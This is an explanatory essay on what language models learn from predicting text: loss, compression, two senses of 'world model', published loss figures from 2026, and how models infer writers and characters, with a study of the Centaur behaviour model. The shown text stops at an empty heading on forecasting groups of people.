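# What language models learn about the world from predicting text, and what text leaves out about bodies and physical action

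## What is a language model trained to do, and what is a world model?

A large language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to follow the text it has received. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on networks of this kind. Companies train them on vast collections of writing, and the finished networks can answer questions about history, chemistry, law and cooking, though nobody programmed the answers into them. Researchers disagree about what such a network has learned. Some think it has formed an internal model of the world that the writing describes, while others think it has stored many patterns of wording, and that writing leaves out much of what people know from having bodies. Understanding this disagreement requires some idea of what the training consists of and what different people mean by "world model".

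### Predicting the next token

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. Given a run of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. The whole list is a probability distribution over the next token. Predicting one token at a time is enough to cover entire documents, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the tokens before it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as

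p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each x is a token and the bar means "given".

The training score comes from the same probabilities. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each position one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and takes the negative natural logarithm. The result is the model's surprise at that token: zero if the model had given it probability one, and larger the less probable the model had made it. With invented probabilities, and starting from the word "I", the sum goes like this:

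| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| I really | like | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The average of the three surprises, 3.61, is the loss, or cross-entropy. Raising the constant e to that power gives the perplexity, here about 37. A model choosing among 37 equally likely tokens at every step would have about the same loss. The low probability for "chocolate" is reasonable without more context, because people like many different things. But if the sentence came at the end of a page about a visit to a Belgian sweet shop, a model that used that page could give "chocolate" a probability of 0.3, and the surprise would drop from 4.61 to 1.20.

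*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes a training loop that starts with random weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine the network's output. The network predicts a stretch of text, the training program computes the loss, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how to adjust each weight so that the actual next tokens would have been more probable. The process then repeats with the next stretch. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the document is the right answer at every position. This is a large part of why the method scales. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) estimates that around ten trillion tokens of internet text are available, compared with perhaps a billion samples of data that record an action together with its physical result.

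Developers measure a network's loss on text kept out of training to find out whether it has learned regularities or merely memorized its documents. In November 2026 OpenAI published such measurements for its own models. Pachocki (2026) argued there, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor (or, equivalently, a compressor) on a very large body of data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the figures, which cover 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Perplexity, which expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices, fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

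Those percentages come from tests on OpenAI's own program code, so they give little direct evidence of how well the models predict a sentence about a staircase or a wet cup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the sample was small and that the older models may have split text into tokens differently from the newer ones, which would change the score. Loss figures are safe to compare only when the models are tested on the same text, split into the same tokens.

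### From base model to assistant

The training described so far is called pretraining, and a network that has had no other training is called a base model. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question, since many questions on the web appear in lists. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early workaround in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The network was still only predicting text, but the most probable continuation was now another helpful reply.

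Post-training changes the model's weights. Developers train the network further on example replies, then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score may reflect people's preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or the answer to a sum is correct.

Raschka's rule of thumb is that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. This seems roughly right, though it may understate the later stages. On Mowshowitz's reading of the OpenAI data, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from the shift to models that work through intermediate steps before answering. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight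 models improve 52%*, Ivanov found a similar but weaker pattern among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models whose base versions predict text equally well, scores on a broad index of abilities still rose over time, about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight reasoning models (52 percent, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75). He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

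Neither finding shows whether post-training teaches a model new facts or helps it retrieve facts it already learned. Either way, a finished assistant's skills are weak evidence of what it learned from predicting text, and base models provide better evidence.

### Two senses of "world model"

The term "world model" has no agreed definition, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. Most uses of the term are close to one of two extremes.

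In the weak sense, a network has a world model if facts about the world can be read from its internal activity and if those facts affect its output. Li and colleagues give this a precise form. Let w be the state of the world, and let α be the process that turns it into the network's input, for instance a person writing a review. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into internal activity. A function g then reads something off that activity. The network contains a world model if

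g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, such as "the reviewer is pleased". In words, inspecting the network gives the same answer as inspecting the world, at least approximately. The function g has to be simple, because a complicated one could work out the answer by itself and would show nothing about the network. In practice g is usually a small trained classifier called a probe.

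In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The activity of a single neuron tracked whether the review was favorable. The researchers then fixed that neuron's value while the network was generating text, and the continuations were negative at zero and positive at one. Fixing the neuron's value matters because a network can carry information that never affects its output.

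Li and colleagues add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. The first excludes facts that an equally simple function could read straight from the input, since the network did not need to compute them. For example, a linear function can recover a rough picture of geography and social structure from mere counts of which words occur near each other. The second excludes facts that the training task directly requires, since the network would be expected to contain them. In general-purpose models, Li and colleagues expect at most "local" world models, which work for some subjects but not others.

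A system can predict well without meeting this definition. For example, a program could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking it up in a stored table of move sequences, but few people would say the table contains a model of the game.

The strong sense asks for more. Here a world model tracks the state of an environment and predicts how that state changes, including after actions that the system has not met before. The core of it is a transition rule, which in Zhu's notation reads

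sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ, e)

The next state depends on the present state s, the action a and the particular environment e. A system with such a rule can simulate a course of action before taking it. Quanta Magazine compared this kind of model to a computational snow globe, a miniature of reality that an AI system consults before acting.

A children's story illustrates the difference between the weak and strong senses of "world model". Andreas, in *Language Models as World Models*, takes it from AI researcher Eugene Charniak's thesis. Janet wants to buy Jack a top, Penny objects that he already has one, and the text stops after "He will". A sensible continuation depends on who owns what. If a probe can find "Jack has a top" in the network's activity, and altering that activity changes the continuation, the network has a world model of the story in the weak sense. To have one in the strong sense,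 it would also have to give the right result when the story develops in an unfamiliar way, for example if Janet buys the top anyway and the shop refuses returns.

There are steps between the weak and strong senses. Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by Andreas, that ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. The lowest is a look-up table, which holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another later. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. A map is enough for the weak sense, but the strong sense requires something close to the simulator.

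Much of the public argument does not distinguish between these kinds of model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that training text "is actually a projection of the world", and that a network trained to predict it learns a compressed and usable representation of people and their circumstances. Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, contrasts "word models" with world models, by which he means systems that predict the results of an agent's actions. Mitchell reads Sutskever as claiming the richer, causal kind of model, so the two men do disagree. But a network could easily satisfy much of what Sutskever describes and still fail LeCun's test. A network that fails at simulation may therefore still contain a map, and finding that map would not refute LeCun.

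Some definitions of a world model settle whether a language model can have one before any experiment is run. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reserves the term for models of the physical world that can handle every perceptual modality, which excludes text-only networks. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, uses the term for the explicit records kept by classical software, such as a video game's list of characters, their locations and what they are carrying. At the other extreme, Dubois counts every language model as a world model of a restricted kind, treating the text so far as the state and the adding of a token as the action. This is formally correct but tells us little, because the only world these actions change is the text. His more interesting claim is that tokens are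 just the interface, and that whatever the network represents about anything outside the text lies in its internal activity.

Zhu accepts a broad definition of a world model but is cautious about the strong sense. Text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict it may well teach a model something about both. But ordinary pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over many steps.

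### What counts as text-only

Another difficulty is that most leading models of 2026 have not learned from text alone. Many are multimodal, meaning that they handle images or sound as well as text. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announces a multimodal Google model small enough to run on a laptop. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports gains in vision and substantial progress on robotics evaluations. Models also learn from running code. When a model in training writes a program and a computer runs it, the result comes from the computer rather than from text a person wrote.

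So if a current assistant solves a physical problem, the ability may come from text, pictures, practice or some mixture, and the developer has usually not published enough to tell which. Failures are a little easier to interpret. If a model that has seen millions of images still misjudges how a cup will tip, text alone probably did not teach it that either. The clearest evidence comes from networks that experimenters know were trained only on text, but these are often older or much smaller than the models in daily use.

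Three more terms describe what might be missing. Grounding is a connection between words and the things they stand for, through perception, action or some other causal link. A person who has eaten chocolate has this connection for the word "chocolate". Sensorimotor knowledge is knowledge of how things look, sound, feel, smell or taste, and of how the body moves with them, such as how hard to press to snap a chocolate bar. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a particular body. For example, a person can break the bar in two, but a fly can't.

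Predicting text may teach a network a great deal about the world, including the people who wrote the text, but much less about bodies and physical action.

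## Why would predicting text reward knowledge of the world?

The program that pretrains a language model contains no lessons in chemistry or history. It only adjusts the weights so that the next token becomes more probable. The usual explanation of how knowledge comes out of this has four steps:

1. Training lowers the loss, the model's average surprise.
2. What people write depends partly on the world, so the next token often depends on a fact that the text so far does not state.
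3. A model that has this fact, or can work it out, gives the right token a higher probability than a model that has to guess. Its loss is therefore lower.
4. A network has too few weights to store all its training text word for word, so training tends to find networks that predict by means of general knowledge.

Hardly anyone denies that writing depends on the world, and a well-informed predictor has a lower loss as a matter of arithmetic. The claim that training finds such a predictor is more doubtful, because it depends on what happens in practice.

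### Prediction as compression

Information theory usually measures surprise in bits, using base-2 logarithms, so a token given probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of ten. Greene explains that this is also the smallest number of bits that can encode the token, if whoever decodes it has the same model.

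Arithmetic coding shows where the number comes from. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the actual first token, divides that among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the last interval is the product of the actual tokens' probabilities. Any number inside that interval identifies the whole text, and writing down such a number takes about −log₂(width) bits, which is the sum of the surprises. Someone with the same model can recover the text by repeating the divisions and checking which share the number falls into each time. The method wastes only a couple of bits on a long text, according to Greene, so a model with a low loss can compress text well.

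A fair compression test counts the size of the model, because the text could otherwise be hidden inside it. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 million bytes, or about 0.84 bits per byte, including the decoder and the pretrained weights. Those weights take up 4.33 million bytes and are the starting point for a larger network, which keeps learning as it works through the file. The decoder repeats this learning, so the file does not have to contain what the network learned along the way. Memorizing a stretch of text afterwards does not help compress it, because the network predicts each stretch before learning from it.

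No model can bring the loss to zero, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. Let P be the true distribution of the next token, given the text so far, and let Q be the model's distribution. The expected loss splits into two parts:

Σ P(x) log₂(1/Q(x)) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x)) + Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

Each sum runs over all possible tokens x. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, which is the average surprise of a perfect predictor. The second is the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

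For example, suppose "The train was" continues with "late" three times out of four and with "early" the rest of the time. The entropy is 0.81 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has an expected loss of 1 bit, of which 0.19 is divergence. A model that gives "late" a probability of 0.99 and "early" 0.01 has an expected loss of 1.67 bits, because its loss is very high when the next word is "early".

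Learning about trains, or about anything else, can lower a model's loss only by reducing the divergence. Nobody can measure the divergence on real text, because nobody knows the true distribution. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reports that Pachocki does not know the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's own test data. A given loss might be nearly all entropy, or the model might still have a lot to learn.

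### The detective novel

Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known illustration of the argument in 2023, in a public conversation with the head of Nvidia. He described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to name the murderer, and the text stops just before the name. The task is to predict the next word.

With five suspects, a reader who has no idea who did it gives each name a probability of 0.2, for a loss of −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits. A reader who has solved the case and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.15 bits. Solving the case lowers the loss by 2.17 bits, and doing so seems to require working out where each person was on the night, what they wanted, and which of them lied.

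Confidence also increases the penalty for being wrong. If the second reader is wrong and has spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other four suspects, the penalty is 5.32 bits. A reader who always bets this way has to be right at least 58 percent of the time to do better than guessing. One who is right 90 percent of the time, as the stated probability implies, has an average penalty of 0.67 bits.

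How much pressure does this put on a network? Spread over a novel of 100,000 tokens, 2.17 bits comes to about 0.00002 bits per token, which is hardly anything. Sutskever's argument works only if the abilities that solve the case are also useful elsewhere. That seems likely, since keeping track of who knows what helps with dialogue on nearly every page. (How well models learn to represent characters and authors is a separate matter.)

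A predictor can also get much of the saving without reasoning from the clues. A reader of many such novels may notice that the murderer tends to be the helpful guest whom nobody suspects, and give that guest a probability of 0.5. If that guest is the murderer, the name takes 1 bit, which saves 1.32 of the 2.17 bits. A network trained on a review of the novel may have memorized the name.

### Where the argument comes from

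The mathematics dates from 1948, when Claude Shannon founded information theory. In 1951 he asked people to guess passages of English letter by letter, and from their guesses he estimated that printed English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The guessers used their knowledge of English and presumably also of the passages' subjects. The figure of 0.84 bits per byte for the Wikipedia file is within Shannon's range, but the comparison is loose because the file contains formatting codes as well as prose.

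In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and takes a weighted average of their predictions, halving a program's weight for every extra bit of length. If the data come from a process that a computer could simulate, the predictions converge on the true probabilities, and the total divergence is no more than roughly the length in bits of the shortest program for that process. This is the theoretical basis for thinking that good prediction favors short general explanations over long lists of cases. But nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, since it would need unlimited computation. A neural network has a fixed size, and training changes it in small steps, each of which has to be an improvement or close to one.

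Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list picked the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder. So there is no reason a perfect predictor of human writing would be only as intelligent as the people who wrote it.

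The same example shows a gap in the argument, because a network may be unable to learn a skill even when it would greatly improve prediction. With primes of a hundred digits, factoring the product would save more than 300 bits on one line, over a hundred times as much as solving the murder. Yudkowsky himself did not expect GPT models to manage it for large primes.

Delétang and colleagues tested the link between compression and ability on a real network in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). They used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. It reduced image patches to 43 percent of their original size and recorded speech to 16 percent, better than PNG and FLAC, the standard formats designed for images and sound. These figures exclude the size of the model, which is far larger than the data it compressed. The results suggest that some of what a network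 learns from text is a general ability to find patterns, though that is not the same as knowing what anything looks or sounds like.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared about thirty public models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Average scores rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits needed to encode each character of text fell. I would not put much weight on the line being straight, because most smooth curves look straight over a short range.

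The correlation itself is harder to dismiss, though developers with the money to train better predictors can usually also prepare them better for benchmarks.

### The loss figures of late 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that leading developers rarely publish their models' losses. He was responding to Pachocki, who had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Between them, they released figures for about four years of models.

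According to Aubard, GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's own held-out code was about 0.99, and GPT-4's was about 0.91. A Chinese-language report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Multiplying by 1.44 to convert from natural logarithms to bits gives about 1.43 bits per token for GPT-3.5 and 1.10 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the tokens are comparable, GPT-6.2 Astra would compress the same code into 23 percent less space than GPT-3.5.

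That gain may seem modest for a period in which models went from writing short programs to proving theorems. The scale does not show which abilities will appear at which loss. Pachocki extrapolates to losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and Aubard reports that he does not know what models could do at those values.

The sharp acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in early 2026 has several possible explanations. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of accumulated research and spare computing power took effect at once. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

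General measures of ability did not accelerate at the same time, which is more puzzling. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report from Techkoll, describes a December 5 note by three researchers at METR, which published Cotra and Denain's analysis. The loss of OpenAI's models has been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, depending on how the trend is fitted, but two indexes that combine many benchmarks show no acceleration. The METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example by working through a problem before answering. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in the loss. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, but Kaplan's comparison fits it well. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index,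 which combines many benchmarks.

| Company | Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
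| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies used different test texts, so their losses are not comparable. The ability scores are not strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed but the score rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so loss is a poor measure of a finished assistant. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 is a better way to judge what models learn from prediction, because neither had the training in extended reasoning that o1 and o3 received. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss of the two and scores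 10 points higher. We would expect this if predicting text rewards knowledge of the world, though it is only one pair of models.

Kaplan has two further objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that capping pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which he considers riskier. The second, according to 机器之心, is that a developer could easily make the loss look worse, for instance by changing how the size of the training steps shrinks toward the end, or by testing on text formatted differently from the training text. Neither change would necessarily weaken the final product. If the loss can change while a model's abilities stay the same, small differences in loss are weak evidence about knowledge.

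### Other ways to predict

The loss depends only on the probabilities, and a model can arrive at good probabilities in many ways. Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, made a text generator out of gzip, a file compression program. Gzip has no learned parameters and compresses text by finding matches in the previous 32 kilobytes. Barry gave it some Shakespeare and a short prompt, then searched for the continuations that compressed best. The output had speakers' names in capital letters, followed by scraps of Elizabethan English and some broken words. It was incoherent but far from random, and all of it came from copying.

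Large language models do much more than this, but they too can save bits through spelling, set phrases and repetition. A model that completes "she slipped on the wet" with "floor" may know something about friction, or only that these words often occur together, and its loss is the same either way. Researchers test models on unfamiliar wording because the shortcut stops working there, which reveals the difference.

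A lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. For example, two models might answer ten questions with two possible answers each. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on eight questions and 0.05 on the other two. The second gives it 0.6 on seven questions and 0.4 on three. The first model favors the right answer more often, but its average loss is higher, at 0.92 bits against 0.91, because its two confident mistakes add so much to the loss.

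Writers also make mistakes, and a good predictor has to predict them. Many documents repeat the myth that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and a model lowers its loss on those documents by giving the myth a high probability. Other documents correct the myth, so the model may also learn that it is false, and distinguishing the two kinds of document helps it predict both. The model learns about the Wall through what people write about it.

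A harder problem is that different worlds can produce the same text. Suppose that two possible worlds, w₁ and w₂, would lead people to write the same documents equally often:

P(text | w₁) = P(text | w₂) for every text

A model with a perfect picture of w₁ and a model with a perfect picture of w₂ would then have the same loss on everything anyone could write, so more text would not help to choose between them. Recipes come close to this. Cooks write "add a pinch of salt" whether their pinches weigh a third of a gram or half a gram, so the phrase doesn't help a model learn the weight. Two worlds rarely produce exactly the same text. Somebody has weighed a pinch of salt and published the result, and that document is evidence for one answer. But a few such documents have little effect on a loss averaged over trillions of tokens.

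### Rare knowledge earns little

A piece of knowledge lowers the average loss by the number of bits it saves each time it helps, multiplied by how often it helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule of grammar saves half a bit once every 1,000 tokens, which lowers the average loss by 0.0005 bits. Knowing how a wet glass behaves in the hand might save 2 bits, but only once every 10 million tokens, which lowers the average loss by 0.0000002 bits. The rule of grammar lowers the average loss 2,500 times as much, although the fact about the glass saves four times as many bits each time it helps.

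The published losses have three decimal places. To lower one of OpenAI's figures by 0.001, a model would have to learn roughly 7,200 separate facts as rare and as useful as the one about the glass, so two models with the same published loss could differ in thousands of such facts. An average over mixed text can also improve while predictions for some rare kind of text, such as instructions for manual work, stay as poor as before. For this reason, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, measured how well models fit 546 separate domains of English and program code.

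The calculation also isn't weighted by importance. A missing comma and a missing "not" on a warning label receive the same penalty if they are equally surprising.

Networks can still learn rare facts. In ten trillion tokens, a fact that helps once every 10 million tokens helps a million times, which may well be enough for a large network to learn it. Rare facts also tend to share causes. Wet glasses, soap, fish and bathroom floors are all slippery for related reasons, so a network that learns something general about slipperiness saves bits in all of these cases. Once a network has learned the common regularities, any further savings must come from rarer or more difficult ones, so it is reasonable to expect further falls in loss to bring new knowledge, including some knowledge of physical things.

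Predicting text rewards only knowledge that changes what people write. Consider the sentence "She picked up the wet glass and drank." To pick up the glass, her fingers had to close at the right moment and press hard enough to stop it from slipping without breaking it. None of this appears in the sentence, and a model can predict every word without knowing it. If the glass does slip, the story may mention that it was wet, and then it helps to know that wet glasses slip. But the text hardly ever depends on how many newtons of grip would have held the glass, so knowing the number would give a model almost no advantage.

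## What does predicting text teach a model about people?

A writer's beliefs, aims and moods shape her text even when she never mentions them. The wording of a sentence about a wet glass depends on whether she is telling a joke or filling in an insurance claim, whether she is annoyed, and whether her reader has met the people involved. The same sentence may reveal nothing about grip, because facts about glasses get into text only when a writer decides to mention them. Text therefore contains far more evidence about people than about glasses.

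Most of the evidence a text gives about its writer is indirect. A restaurant review rarely begins with "I am a disappointed regular customer", but the first sentence may make this obvious, and the rest of the review depends on it. To use such clues, a model has to infer what kind of person probably wrote the words so far, then use that to predict the next word.

### Guessing who is writing

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from a simple picture of a writer. A person has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. Together these produce an intention to communicate something, and the intention produces the words. A language model in training receives only the words. The best possible prediction from them is

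P(next | text) = Σ P(writer | text) × P(next | text, writer)

where the sum runs over all kinds of writer. The first factor is the probability that a given kind of person wrote the text so far, and the second is the probability that such a person would continue with this word. Each new word changes the first factor, because it favors the writers who were most likely to use it. A network need not carry out the sum explicitly, but to reach the lowest possible loss it has to arrive at the same probabilities.

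Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author, who write equal shares of it. A-type authors believe one list of statements and B-type authors believe another. O-type authors believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements that its one author believes, and nothing in it identifies the author. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the lists are equally long and have no statements in common. An O-type author then picks from list A half the time, and a perfect predictor reasons as follows:

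| Statements so far, all from list A | Probability that the author is A-type | Probability that the next statement is from list A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A predictor that ignores the author always gives each list a probability of 0.50, so its loss from predicting which list the next statement comes from is one bit every time. After five statements from list A, the perfect predictor's loss on a sixth from that list is only 0.02 bits.

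Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. At the fifth token, a probe could read the author's type from the network's internal activity with 98 percent accuracy. If each statement is one token, this is about the best possible, because one time in sixteen an O-type author picks five statements in a row from the same list by chance. When Andreas started the network from the average activity for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89 percent of the time. The network learned which opinions go together in one author, although its articles contradict one another, just as the encyclopedia's do.

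Product reviews are a real example of such a collection, because each reviewer is fairly consistent but reviewers disagree with one another. The neuron that Radford and colleagues found in their review network distinguished favorable from unfavorable reviews with 92 percent accuracy, although the network never received star ratings.

The apparent writer of a text can also change which facts a model states. Andreas describes an experiment by Stephanie Lin and colleagues with questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. The model answered truthfully about 38 percent of the time after an ordinary series of questions and answers, 58 percent after an introduction that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20 percent after an introduction full of conspiracy theories. Neither introduction contained information about the test questions, so the model could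 already give more correct answers than it normally did, but it gave them only when the text seemed to come from someone who would know them. It was still wrong 42 percent of the time as Professor Smith, so imitating an expert does not supply knowledge the model lacks.

### Characters with different beliefs

To predict fiction, a model has to account for the characters as well as the author. Marks and colleagues had the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a story from its beginning. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice president job. She doesn't know that David has been trying to get the same job for months. When she asks him for a reference, he writes a lukewarm one to protect his own chances.

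This is sensible of David, because a warm reference would help his rival and an outright refusal might make Linda suspicious. Marks and colleagues conclude that completing the story requires a model of what both characters believe and want, and of the story's implied author. "Requires" may be too strong, because rivalry at work is a common plot and the network could have reproduced how such stories usually go.

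A more informative test is to change one fact about a character and see whether the continuation changes. Andreas did this with a version of GPT-3 that had received some post-training. In the story, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If Pat is described as a physicist, the model has Pat predict that they will fall at the same rate. If Pat is described as never having seen the demonstration, the model has Pat predict that the ball will land first, then explains why this is wrong. The model changes Pat's beliefs without changing the physics.

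The same model wrote a passage whose narrator says they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then says their mother always made it for them as a child. No sincere writer with a clear memory would write this. Andreas attributes such errors to the model failing to infer the writer's state of mind, or to use it consistently. A network does not settle on an author before it generates text. Each word it produces narrows the range of people who could be writing, and later words have to fit someone still in that range.

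A character's abilities and aims can therefore differ from what is true of the network in general. Post-training makes one character, a helpful assistant, much more probable than the others.

### What pretraining supplies and what fine-tuning adds

A convincing character may still behave differently from real people. Psychologists have decades of records of what people chose in experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model built from such records. The researchers converted 160 experiments into plain text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. A typical record explains a game with two slot machines, then lists which button the participant pressed each time and how many points they won.

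Centaur is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, a text-only model from Meta. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a narrower set of examples. Binz and colleagues left Llama's weights unchanged and added new weights equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. They trained these on data from 90 percent of the participants and calculated the loss only on the participants' choices. The table gives that loss for people or experiments that were not in the training data.

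| Test | Specialized psychological model | Llama without fine-tuning | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | none | 1.92 | 1.65 |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave about 64 percent probability to the choice a person actually made. Llama without fine-tuning typically gave it about 56 percent.

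The Llama column is the best guide to what a model learns from pretraining. On the first two tests, Llama came close to the models psychologists had designed for these tasks, despite having no special training on human choices. When the task changed, it did much better than the specialized model. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by another 0.12 to 0.27. The gain on logical reasoning suggests that some of what Centaur learned applies to people in general, not just to the games in its training data.

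In these tests the models also received each participant's earlier choices, which makes prediction easier. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur play some games from beginning to end, with its own earlier choices in place of a participant's. In one gambling task it scored 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people.

Centaur's success may mean less than this suggests. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the records of the four tasks on which it fits people best. They deleted the instructions in one condition, deleted everything except the buttons pressed in another, and in a third replaced the instructions with an order always to choose the button J. Centaur still predicted the choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two of the four when it had only the button presses.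 Its predictions were best with the real instructions, so it does use them somewhat.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. This seems right for the condition with only button presses, and it probably applies to Llama too, which received the same earlier choices. The false instructions are weaker evidence, because the records showed that participants did not press J every time, and a good predictor should infer that they were not following the instruction.

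Shortcuts of this kind can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. In *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) tested methods that predict behavior from language models' numerical summaries of a task description. Under new experimental conditions, some of the predictions reversed the true relationship, and the standard checks had not revealed the problem beforehand.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, replies that Centaur leads toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so better prediction alone will not show which is right.

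Fine-tuning also helps models predict survey answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies that were not in the training data, this improved the match between their strongest model's predictions and the distribution of people's answers by 36 percent.

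### Forecasting what groups of people will do

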